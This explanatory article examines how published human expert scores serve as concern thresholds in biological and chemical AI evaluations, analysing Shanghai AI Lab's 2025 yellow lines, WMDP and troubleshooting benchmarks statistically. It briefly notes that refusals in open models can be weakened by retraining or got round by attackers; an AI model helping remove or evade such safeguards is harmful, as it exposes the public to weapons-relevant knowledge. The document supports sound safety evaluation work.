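# Published human expert scores as thresholds for concern in dual-use AI evaluations

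## What an expert baseline is and why it is used as a danger threshold

In AI safety testing, an expert baseline is the score that human specialists got on a test, which evaluators compare with a model's score. It matters most in biology and chemistry, where developers and outside evaluators check whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Many of them use the expert score from the paper that introduced the test as a threshold for concern. They treat a model that scores above it as possibly dangerous and respond with further testing or safeguards.

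### Dual-use evaluations and their scores

These evaluations test dual-use abilities, which serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause serious harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop new pharmaceuticals but might also help terrorists develop new toxins. Because the same knowledge has both uses, evaluators can rarely sort a model's answers into harmless and dangerous ones. Instead, they usually measure how much the model knows and then decide what level of knowledge is cause for concern.

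McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting such tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and distinguish benchmarks from human uplift studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as internet search, often in a randomised trial. A trial needs participants, supervision and time, while a finished benchmark needs only a model to answer it. Benchmarks are common in the reports developers publish with new models.

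The simplest benchmark questions are multiple choice, with one right answer. Software compares the model's choices with the answer key, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing inflates the score. With four options, someone who knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 60% corresponds to knowing about 47% of the material. Open-ended questions largely remove the guessing, but human specialists or another AI model following a rubric must grade the answers. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they checked an automatic grader against human graders and how closely the two agreed.

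Scores also vary with chance and with elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's full ability). On a test of 100 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a model that scores four points above the experts may be no better than they are. The experts' score also has a margin of error, which is large if only a few people took the test.

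### What goes into an expert baseline

Human scores are calculated the same way, but the researchers who collect them must also decide who counts as an expert, how many take part, how much time they get, whether they may search the internet, and whether to publish the group's average or its best result.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, is not a dual-use evaluation, but it shows how much work a careful baseline takes. The researchers recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models had. The expert baseline was the best human attempt on each task, which is a stricter standard than the average. If two experts score 50% and 70%, a model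 that scores 65% is above their average but below the baseline.

Developers' reports on dual-use tests often leave out details about the human baseline. According to McCaslin and colleagues, developers may report that a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Under their standard, developers should therefore report who was in the human sample, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between the human and model versions of the test. McCaslin and colleagues still regard expert performance as often the most informative comparison. Many readers see it as the threshold of high competence, and it is more stable than a comparison with other models, which changes with each new release.

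### Capability thresholds and risk estimates

Risk depends on the world into which a developer releases a model, but an evaluation score describes only the model. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk. Other industries set such limits numerically. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public counts as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year.

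A capability threshold sets a limit on what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. It is common largely because evaluators can test a capability far more easily than they can estimate a risk. Koessler and colleagues, however, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. They think developers have mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict. They recommend that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how capabilities could lead to harm, and finally set the capability threshold where the estimated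 risk would exceed the acceptable level.

An expert baseline is one step further removed from risk than a capability threshold, because a test score is only a proxy for a capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, quotes a framework that uses "indicative thresholds", levels of test performance that the developer fixed in advance as a sign that a deployment may have reached a capability threshold. The reviewers found no quantitative probability for any specific risk in that framework. An evaluator who adopts the experts' score as the indicative threshold has chosen the test result that triggers concern, but that score does not measure how much more likely an attack becomes at that point.

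### The argument from scarce expertise

Why put the line at expert accuracy at all? Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) contains a fairly full version of the reasoning. Models can put expert-level concepts into accessible language, the laboratory argues, and so lower the barriers to hazardous knowledge that only highly trained specialists used to have. Its charts mark expert scores with dashed lines as levels of concern, and it built its early-warning "yellow lines" partly from them. The underlying argument has four steps:

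1. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes specialist expertise, which few people have.
2. This scarcity keeps most people who might want such a weapon from making one.
3. A model that answers specialist questions as well as specialists do makes their expertise available to anyone who can use the model.
4. Expert parity, the point at which the model's score equals the experts', is therefore a natural place to raise an alarm.

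There is some reason to use expert scores as a danger threshold. A researcher whose experiment fails would normally turn to a more experienced colleague, and a model that diagnoses the fault as reliably could take the colleague's place. Shanghai AI Lab cites experts who hypothesize that help with laboratory troubleshooting would give significant uplift to novices as well as to skilled individuals and small groups. These hypotheses concern who would benefit and do not identify a score at which the benefit begins.

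The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker than it looks. How much a novice gains from a model depends on how much better it is than what the novice could manage otherwise. A model well below expert level may already be far better than anything the novice has, in which case a threshold set at expert parity is too late. If the internet already supplies the same answers, a model may cross the threshold while adding little. Parity is easy to recognise, but nothing in the first three steps shows that danger starts there.

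The argument also depends on four assumptions, one of which is that the test measures the skills that are scarce. Shanghai AI Lab distinguishes scientific knowledge, which matters mainly when someone chooses and designs a weapon, from troubleshooting, which matters when someone tries to build it. It describes technical execution as often the primary barrier at the building stage. If so, a model could match experts on a factual quiz by showing a skill that was never scarce. The laboratory also left out autonomous biological research and the combination of language models with specialised biological tools, because no standardised benchmarks existed for them.

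Experts and models must also have taken the same test. Differences in the questions, answer format, time allowed or permitted tools can change either score by more than the gap between them. *TasteVal* used shared budgets to try to prevent such differences. An evaluator who copies a human score from an older paper cannot control how the humans were tested and can only try to reproduce those conditions for the model.

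Using an expert score as a danger threshold also assumes that good answers lead to successful action. Shanghai AI Lab concedes that multiple-choice tests represent real threats poorly, because a person attempting the work faces open-ended problems with no list of options. It calls its benchmarks proxies and describes uplift studies, which observe people working with a model, as the more direct measure.

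Finally, an expert baseline works as a danger threshold only if lack of knowledge is a major obstacle to causing harm. Someone with perfect instructions may still lack a laboratory, the materials or the practical skill to carry them out. The more these other obstacles matter, the less difference it makes if expert knowledge becomes widely available.

An expert-parity threshold can overstate or understate danger, depending on which of these assumptions fails. A test of knowledge that was never scarce produces false alarms, while weak elicitation produces false reassurance because it hides ability that a determined user might bring out.

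### Practical reasons for using a published score

Much of the appeal of a published expert score is probably convenience. The next evaluator can use it for free, whereas the 24 experts in *TasteVal* needed a total of between 96 and 384 paid hours for reading alone. The score is also the same for every developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that risk thresholds be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model, and a published percentage comes closer to that than a phrase such as "significant assistance".

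The expert score also exists before the model does. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits in advance guards against motivated reasoning, because a company has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable once it has a product to release. Their argument is about risk thresholds, but it also applies to scores. Lay readers can also understand a model outscoring specialists more easily than a half-point change in a composite index.

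A test's creators usually collect a human score to show how difficult the questions are, which doesn't establish whether danger begins at that score. An evaluator who reuses the score as a danger threshold has to justify that use separately.

### The industry's threshold: help for non-experts

The companies' own frameworks generally use a different threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes an emerging consensus. Under it, the core threshold is whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. No test score or human expert is part of this definition. As of May 2025, Anthropic's version concerned people with a basic science or engineering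 background and compared the model with the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI's concerned novices with a basic relevant technical background and compared the model with the tools available in 2021.

An evaluator who uses an expert baseline checks whether the model scores higher than experts on a benchmark. An evaluator who applies the consensus threshold has to find out whether novices do significantly better at a relevant task when they have the model in addition to ordinary resources. Neither result implies the other. Novices may gain a great deal from a model that scores below the experts, or almost nothing from one that scores above them, because they do not know what to ask or cannot carry out the advice.

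The Frontier Model Forum's brief lists expert-level scientific reasoning among five capabilities that may indicate that a model has crossed the threshold, alongside help with acquiring materials and with designing a weapon. But the Forum wants evaluators to judge each capability against other available resources and to combine several kinds of evidence, since a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive. It adds that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as limited access to a laboratory or to dangerous materials.

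The consensus threshold is also difficult to apply. Nobody has defined "significant", so developers must use their judgement, which the Frontier Model Forum admits makes it harder to compare companies consistently. Nor is it settled which year's resources models should be compared with. If evaluators compare each model with whatever is available at the time, a steady rise in absolute capability may look like no increase. If they keep using the resources of 2021 or 2023, the comparison gradually stops reflecting what an attacker could really use. These difficulties make a fixed expert percentage appealing to evaluators, even though it measures something else.

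### What surveyed experts wanted from thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how specialists in AI and AI policy think such thresholds should be set. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Not everyone answered every question, and about 130 rated the statements on how to justify a threshold.

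For capability thresholds, respondents most strongly supported using threat models, which describe how particular factors could lead to harm (a mean of 1.05). Support was weaker for uplift studies (0.61) and for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.54). None of the 98 statements proposed an expert's test score as a threshold, so the survey cannot show whether respondents would have accepted one. They agreed strongly that outside parties should be able to verify a threshold (1.56, the highest mean in the survey), which a published score makes easier. They agreed less strongly that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

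Respondents agreed much more strongly that a threshold should rest on explicit arguments for why systems beyond it would pose severe risks (1.42). By that standard, an expert score is only as good as the argument from scarce expertise and the assumptions behind it. Respondents also agreed that the limits of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). Private-sector respondents agreed less strongly than the rest (0.67 against 1.46), but Schuett and colleagues caution that the sample was small and unevenly split between sectors, so this difference is suggestive at most.

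## Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report: expert scores as warning lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of risk, including help with biological and chemical weapons. For biology and chemistry, it averaged expert scores from earlier papers with some figures of its own to set "yellow lines", or warning thresholds. A reader with the published percentages can recalculate each line and see which models score above or below it.

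The lines affect what a developer should do under the underlying framework, which the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. A developer may routinely deploy a model in the green zone, with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

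The dashed lines on the report's charts show the experts' accuracy on single tests. The yellow lines mark thresholds on a safety score that combines several tests. This score falls when a model makes fewer errors or refuses fewer harmful requests, so a model crosses a yellow line by dropping below it. A model often crosses one kind of line but not the other.

### Test conditions

Shanghai AI Lab describes its testing setup as low elicitation. The models had no tools such as web search or biological databases. The lab ran each test once, except for a set of 33 cloning problems, which it ran three times. Models that reason at length before answering had no output limit and ran at high reasoning effort where that setting existed. The others were limited to 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The lab tested three models with extended reasoning both on and off, so its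 tables have 21 rows for 18 models.

The lack of tools makes some of the expert comparisons nearly meaningless. The laboratory used six parts of LAB-Bench, a collection of questions about practical biology research, and four of those parts are meant for test-takers who can look things up. On questions about the supplementary material of research papers, the best model scored 37.8% and the experts 85%. On questions about biological databases, the figures were 33.5% and 75%. Shanghai AI Lab urges caution in interpreting these results and leaves all four parts out of its yellow lines.

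### The line for laboratory troubleshooting

The yellow line for troubleshooting uses two tests. BioLP-Bench has 800 test cases, each a biological laboratory protocol with a deliberate error that would make the procedure fail. The model must find that error and ignore harmless changes, and another AI model grades its answer. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, has multiple-choice questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Shanghai AI Lab gives expert accuracy as 38.4% on BioLP-Bench and 79.0% on ProtocolQA, and took both figures from the papers that introduced the tests.

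To get the line, the laboratory converted both scores into error rates and averaged them:

- BioLP-Bench: 100 − 38.4 = 61.6%
- ProtocolQA: 100 − 79.0 = 21.0%
- Yellow line: (61.6 + 21.0) / 2 = 41.3%

The same calculation for the five models that came closest to the line gives these results:

| | BioLP-Bench errors (%) | ProtocolQA errors (%) | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (yellow line) | 61.6 | 21.0 | 41.30 |
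| o4-mini | 54.9 | 35.2 | 45.05 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 55.4 | 36.1 | 45.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0 | 30.6 | 46.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 69.7 | 26.8 | 48.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.1 | 23.1 | 51.10 |

No model crossed the laboratory's yellow line, but two beat the experts on BioLP-Bench. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 44.6%. With 800 test cases, o4-mini's score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so luck in its answers is unlikely to explain its 6.7-point lead, although the experts' score is uncertain as well. Shanghai AI Lab wrote that this result could be a "concerning threshold crossing". o4-mini stayed on the safe side of the yellow line because it trailed the experts by 14.2 points on ProtocolQA, which outweighed its BioLP-Bench lead when the scores were averaged.

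Averaging scores from two tests reduces the risk of reading too much into a high score on one, which may reflect a narrow skill or exposure to similar questions in training. But the average gives points on the two tests equal weight, even though the tests are very different. ProtocolQA is multiple-choice, so guessing helps, while BioLP-Bench is not. A model with a perfect score on ProtocolQA would cross the warning line with only 17.4% on BioLP-Bench, less than half the experts' score.

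A user can also switch between models. If someone used o4-mini to find errors in protocols and DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions like those in ProtocolQA, the pair would have a safety score of (54.9 + 23.1) / 2 = 39.0%, below the warning line. The laboratory tested each model separately, as evaluators normally do, so every model passed.

Elicitation probably mattered more than the choice of average. Turning on extended reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safety score by 6.25 points, from 54.5% to 48.25%. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Claude 4 Sonnet only with extended reasoning off, and its score was 4.45 points from the threshold. A drop as large as its predecessor's would have taken it across, though these data don't show whether it would have dropped that much. The laboratory suspects that models may already have passed the threshold under moderate or high elicitation.

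### The line for hazardous biological knowledge

WMDP-Biology (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. The expert score is 60.5%, the result of two specialists working without outside resources. All 21 rows of the laboratory's table show higher scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored lowest at 71.6%, and o4-mini scored highest at 87.7%.

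Shanghai AI Lab calls this saturation, meaning that models now score too high for the test to separate them by the standard in question. The dashed line at 60.5% is then of little use as a danger threshold for deciding which models need attention. Either every model down to about seven billion parameters is cause for concern, or the line is in the wrong place. The laboratory leans towards alarm, arguing that hazardous knowledge could now be readily accessible to threat actors of all skill levels.

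Its yellow line is more complicated. It adds three further measures to WMDP-Biology: how accurately a model predicts whether a protein is toxic, how often it refuses explicitly harmful questions from a benchmark called SciKnowEval, and how often it refuses the more elaborate requests in another benchmark, SOSBench-Biology. For the two knowledge tests, the laboratory counts errors. For the other two measures, it counts refusals. The line is the average of four target values:

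(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4 = 54.9%, which the laboratory rounds to 55%.

Only the 39.5 comes from a measured expert score. The 20 corresponds to 80% accuracy in predicting toxicity, which Shanghai AI Lab "preliminarily set" as expert level without testing any experts. The two 80s are minimum refusal rates, which are a policy choice and have no human equivalent because refusal rates don't measure a person's expertise. The human score contributes 9.9 of the warning line's 54.9 points.

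Three models show how the components work against each other:

| | Yellow line (%) | Claude 4 Sonnet (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on WMDP-Biology | 39.5 | 17.0 | 12.9 | 28.4 |
| Errors in predicting toxicity | 20.0 | 27.8 | 13.3 | 52.0 |
| Refusals of explicitly harmful questions | 80.0 | 93.6 | 89.9 | 100.0 |
| Refusals on SOSBench-Biology | 80.0 | 87.7 | 95.6 | 74.0 |
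| Safety score | 54.9 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 63.6 |

Claude 4 Sonnet answered 83.0% of the WMDP-Biology questions correctly, 22.5 points more than the experts, but was still on the safe side of the line because of its refusals. If it had refused exactly 80% of the requests in both refusal tests, its safety score would have been 51.2%, and with the same knowledge it would have been on the unsafe side. Llama 3.1 8B was the only other model on the safe side. The remaining 19 rows, including o4-mini, were on the unsafe side.

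The average can also give the same safety score to models that pose different risks. A model that knew every answer and refused every harmful request and a model that got every knowledge question wrong and refused nothing would both score 50%, which is in the yellow zone. An attacker might learn a great deal from the first model after getting round its refusals, but could learn nothing accurate from the second.

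Refusals are worth counting because they affect what an ordinary user can get from a released model. Claude 4 Sonnet usually refuses harmful requests, and an evaluation of the product's safety should take that into account. But refusals don't show whether a model knows as much as an expert, and a model's refusal rate can change while its knowledge stays the same. Thirteen of the 18 models were open, so people could download and retrain them, which may weaken or remove the refusals. For those models in particular, a high refusal rate is poor evidence that users can't get the knowledge.

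Shanghai AI Lab also published a chart that avoids this problem by plotting hazardous knowledge on one axis and refusals on the other. The chart separates models that lack the knowledge from those that have it but decline to share it, which the yellow line does not. Refusal rates varied widely among the models with the most hazardous knowledge, and the laboratory suggests that the two properties may be independent, which would be a good reason not to add them together.

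The results for the two Claude models also depended heavily on figures the laboratory chose. Claude 4 Sonnet would have crossed the line if the laboratory had required a refusal rate of 84% instead of 80%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have stayed on the safe side if it had required 76%. The assumed expert score for predicting toxicity also mattered. If the laboratory had assumed 73% instead of 80%, the line would have risen to 56.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet would have fallen just below it. Shanghai AI Lab offers no evidence that toxicologists would score closer to 80% than to 73%.

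### The chemical line

The warning line for chemistry is the average of five components. Expert accuracy on the 408 questions of WMDP-Chemistry was 43.3%, again based on two specialists, which gives an error rate of 56.7%. For two tests of knowledge about toxicity and safety, the laboratory assumed an expert level of 80%, which gives an error rate of 20% for each. It required refusal rates of 80% for the remaining two components. The warning line is (56.7 + 20 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 5 = 51.3%.

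Here too, every model outscored the experts on the WMDP questions, with scores from 53.2% to 79.4%. Only Llama 3.1 8B stayed on the safe side of the yellow line. Of the others, o4-mini came closest, scoring 51.1%, about 0.3 points below the line, a difference far too small to measure reliably with a single run.

The chemical result is mainly evidence of weak safeguards, although nearly every model crossed a line that incorporates an expert baseline. Most crossed it because they were willing to answer harmful questions. Qwen 2.5 72B refused 1.3% of the explicitly harmful chemistry questions, and DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3%. If all the models had refused 80% in both refusal tests, none would have crossed the line, even though they outscored the experts on WMDP-Chemistry. On the other two knowledge tests, the best scores were 47.7% and 62.9%, far below the assumed expert level of 80%.

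### The verdict and its caveats

Shanghai AI Lab concluded that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. That conclusion is cautious, given that 19 of 21 rows crossed the biological knowledge line and 20 crossed the chemical one. In its table of overall results, the lab gave protocol troubleshooting the same rating as its cyber tests, which fits the finding that no model crossed the 41.3% line.

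The laboratory is cautious because it doubts its own lines. It calls them practical "only as a preliminary reference" and wants detailed threat modelling before anyone relies on them, so it did not treat crossing a line as settling which zone a model belonged in. This is a sensible way to use an expert baseline if a closer investigation follows. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, because the report does not specify any test result that would have moved a model from "cannot rule out" to a firm yes or no.

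Shanghai AI Lab notes as a caveat that earlier studies found that GPT-4 answered between 60% and 75% of WMDP questions correctly, yet a range of tested models gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone. GPT-4 therefore scored close to or above the biology experts' 60.5% at a time when trials could not detect a benefit to users. These studies are older than the models in the report, so they do not show that o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1 would be equally unhelpful, but they are evidence against treating a score above 60.5% as a sign that a model makes an attack easier.

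Other limitations would make the report underestimate danger. Weak elicitation may have hidden some of the models' abilities, and the laboratory lacked access to more hazardous private tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. It also expected models to change so quickly that its threshold assessments could be obsolete within months. The uplift studies, by contrast, suggest that the expert line overestimates danger, and the report does not provide enough information to determine which effect is larger.

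### Cyber lines without an expert baseline

The laboratory handled cyber attacks differently. For CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises taken from professional-level competitions, it set the yellow line at a safety score of 0.6. The safety score is the share of exercises that a model fails, so a model crosses the line when it solves more than 16 of the 40. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, with 10. For PACEbench, the laboratory's own collection of simulated attacks, the line was 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest safety score, about 0.58.

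Shanghai AI Lab's yellow lines of 0.6 and 0.5 are round numbers that aren't derived from human scores. The lab says it based them on its empirical results but doesn't explain why it chose those values. It had human data, which it used to describe how hard the tasks were, not to set the lines. For each CyBench exercise, it knew how long the fastest human team had taken, and it found that models mostly solved exercises that people had solved in under 11 minutes. For the known software flaws in PACEbench, it knew that between 28% and 86% of practitioners on a training platform had succeeded.

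Critics of the 41.3% line, which is based on expert scores, can look up who the experts were and dispute whether their scores are a fair standard, but there is little to examine behind a fixed line of 0.6. On the other hand, a fixed line does not imply a comparison with human ability that the data may not support. In both areas, the laboratory proposed the lines in the same report as the models' results, so neither set has the protection against motivated reasoning that comes from setting a threshold beforehand. The expert scores were older, but the decision to average them and the 80% figures were new.

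The summary's verdicts on the two areas are also hard to compare, because the laboratory set the warning lines differently. The summary says that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks, and that most models might be in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The laboratory drew the cyber lines well beyond what any model had achieved, but built the biological and chemical knowledge lines partly from human scores that every model had already passed. The verdicts therefore don't necessarily mean that the models were more dangerous in biology than in hacking. The cyber chapter also says that the laboratory could not rule out that a model had crossed the yellow line, but the summary omits this.

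### Later versions and other monitoring

Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of the report in February 2026. It covered 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and updated five areas: cyber attacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The report still listed biological and chemical risks but gave no new results for them, so the laboratory neither revised the three yellow lines nor applied them to the newer models, although it had predicted that such assessments would become outdated within months. It repeated the warnings about insufficient elicitation and missing uplift studies. The project's *Publications* page lists no numbered version after 1.5.

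Concordia AI continued to use expert scores on a public platform that monitors models from 15 developers. In the platform's first results, for the third quarter of 2025, four models outscored the experts on BioLP-Bench, two more than in the July report. On LAB-Bench's questions about DNA and protein sequences, GPT-5 scored 71.5%, compared with the experts' 79%. The platform reports refusal rates separately, so readers can see when a model has outscored the experts even if it refuses most harmful requests.

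By 2026, high scores were also common on other biology tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that runs a dashboard of AI results in biology, reports that leading models have surpassed human-expert baselines and are still improving. SecureBio measures both capabilities and how well safeguards work, and combines the capability results in a separate index that can keep rising after a model has passed the experts.

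## The WMDP benchmark: a threshold resting on two experts

Every model in Shanghai AI Lab's report beat the expert scores on WMDP, which were 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test for a different use, research on unlearning. In unlearning, developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, and the researchers wanted a public test that would show whether the removal had worked.

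### What the test measures

Academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The whole set, which also covers cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000. A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about material close to the hazardous knowledge, such as earlier steps, neighbouring topics and single components. They also removed questions that specialists flagged as sensitive. They report 1,520 questions in biology and 412 in chemistry, while Shanghai AI Lab used sets of 1,273 and 408.

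Some evidence supports this indirect approach. Li and colleagues tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. A WMDP score therefore probably tracks knowledge of more hazardous facts, at least when they are tested in the same multiple-choice form.

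In an unlearning experiment, the natural reference point is 25%, the score expected from guessing. The paper's method lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. That comparison doesn't need an expert score, which may be why the paper's results tables include none and instead compare models with chance and GPT-4.

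Li and colleagues considered using WMDP as a warning sign. They suggested that a model scoring above "a particular threshold" could be tested more fully, for example by biosecurity experts who try to misuse it, but they proposed no number. They also thought low scores were more informative than high ones, because a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon.

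### Where the expert scores came from

Shanghai AI Lab attributes both expert scores to a 2025 study by Dev and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The two biology experts and two chemistry experts had no outside resources. The biology experts had at most a week, but the lab mentions no time limit for chemistry. It also does not give the experts' individual scores or specialities.

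Answering 1,273 questions in a 40-hour week leaves just under two minutes for each. The experts had to rely on memory, while an attacker or a biologist at work could look things up. Their score is a reasonable measure of what two people could recall quickly, but an expert with a search engine and more time might do much better.

Models had also passed these expert scores before anyone used them as a threshold. In the 2024 paper, Zephyr-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters, scored 65.5% in biology and 44.2% in chemistry, and GPT-4 scored 81.6% and 59.7%. Because the experts and models answered slightly different question sets, Zephyr's 0.9-point lead over the experts in chemistry is meaningless, but its five-point lead in biology is harder to dismiss. A developer who adopted the biology threshold in 2025 therefore chose one that Zephyr had probably passed at least a year earlier.

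The biology score has nevertheless become a common reference point. Ho and Berg's (2025) analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, took its human baseline for WMDP from the same RAND study. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* compares OpenAI o1's score of about 87% with a human expert baseline of 60%, though it acknowledges that WMDP concentrates on theory. The comparison is less striking given that the baseline comes from two specialists answering from memory.

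### Why two people cannot fix an expert level

Suppose the two biologists scored 55% and 66%. These scores are invented, but their average, 60.5%, matches the published result. How precisely do they estimate the average score of all biologists with similar qualifications?

The two scores have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so their average has a standard error of 7.8/√2 = 5.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2 standard errors either way for a large sample, but 12.7 for a sample of two, because the spread between experts is almost unknown. The resulting interval is 60.5 ± 70 points, which is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100. Even an 80% interval runs from about 44% to 77%. Ten experts with the same spread would have given a 95% interval of about ± 6 points.

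A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. A randomly chosen expert is as likely to score above the median expert as below. If an evaluator picks two, there is a 50% chance that both fall on the same side of the median, which puts the median outside the range between their scores. The chance that the median expert scored between 55% and 66% would therefore be 50%.

Because the test has 1,273 questions, chance adds an error of only about 1.4 points to one person's score. The test therefore measures the two experts quite precisely, but an evaluator cannot tell from their scores how far other experts differ from them.

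But a 95% interval wider than the scale is too pessimistic, since nobody thinks the average biologist might score 5% or 100%. If experience with other tests suggested a standard deviation of 10 points between experts, the interval for the average would run from about 47% to 74%. Llama 3.1 8B (71.6%) and Qwen 2.5 7B (73.5%) would fall inside it, and the other 19 scores in Shanghai AI Lab's table would lie above it. The small sample therefore makes it doubtful that the smallest models beat the average expert, but it probably does not explain the lead of a model such as o4-mini, which scored 87.7%.

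The choice of the two experts could matter as much as their number, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that choice. WMDP's biology questions range from the history of weapons programmes to viral vectors, which researchers use in gene therapy, so almost any specialist has to answer many questions outside their field. The mismatch is greater in chemistry. In the 2024 version, 121 of the 412 chemistry questions concern obtaining materials, deploying a weapon or avoiding detection, which an ordinary chemist has little professional reason to know about. A low score from two chemists may mean that the questions are hard, or that chemists are the wrong experts for many of them.

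The uncertainty carries over into any figure calculated from the baseline. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that several matched or exceeded expert level on WMDP's biology questions. A forum post of the same title about the study puts the tests on a common scale with the formula (model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy), so that 0 means parity with experts and 1 a perfect score. With the RAND baseline, o4-mini would get 0.69. It would get 0.75 if the average expert scored 50%, and 0.59 if the average expert scored 70%. The study ran each benchmark ten times, which reduces the noise in the models' scores but not the uncertainty in the expert baseline.

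### Correcting for guessing

The scores on both sides also include lucky guesses. If p is the score and everyone guesses blindly whenever they do not know the answer, the share of answers known is

k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

For the biology experts this gives (0.605 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. The table applies the same correction to the other scores.

| | Score (%) | Share known after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
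| **Biology** | | |
| Two experts | 60.5 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5 | 65 |
| o4-mini | 87.7 | 84 |
| **Chemistry** | | |
| Two experts | 43.3 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4 | 73 |

The correction applies the same rule to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking. It does widen the gaps by a third, increasing o4-mini's lead in biology from 27 to 36 points. On this estimate, the biologists knew just under half of the answers and the chemists knew 24%. Whatever the reason for the chemists' low score, 24% is a strange threshold for "expert level".

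The formula assumes blind guessing, which is a simplification. Someone who can always rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two will score about 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers, although they knew none outright. The formula would also be wrong for experts who left questions blank. Li and colleagues took whichever of the four options a model rated most likely as its answer, so the models never left a blank. If the two chemists skipped questions they were unsure of, their 43.3% would include few lucky guesses, and a fair comparison would correct only the models' scores.

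### Answering without the question

A test-taker can also beat chance without knowing the subject if the right option stands out, for instance by being longer or more specific than the others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, checked WMDP's biology set for this by showing three models the options but not the questions. All three chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%.

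Luck alone is unlikely to explain all 405. Three models guessing independently would all be right on one question in 64, or about 20 questions. Models tend to make similar guesses, but even if all three had made the same blind guess every time, they would have been right together on about 318. The researchers excluded those 405 questions as answerable by shortcuts and named the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust.

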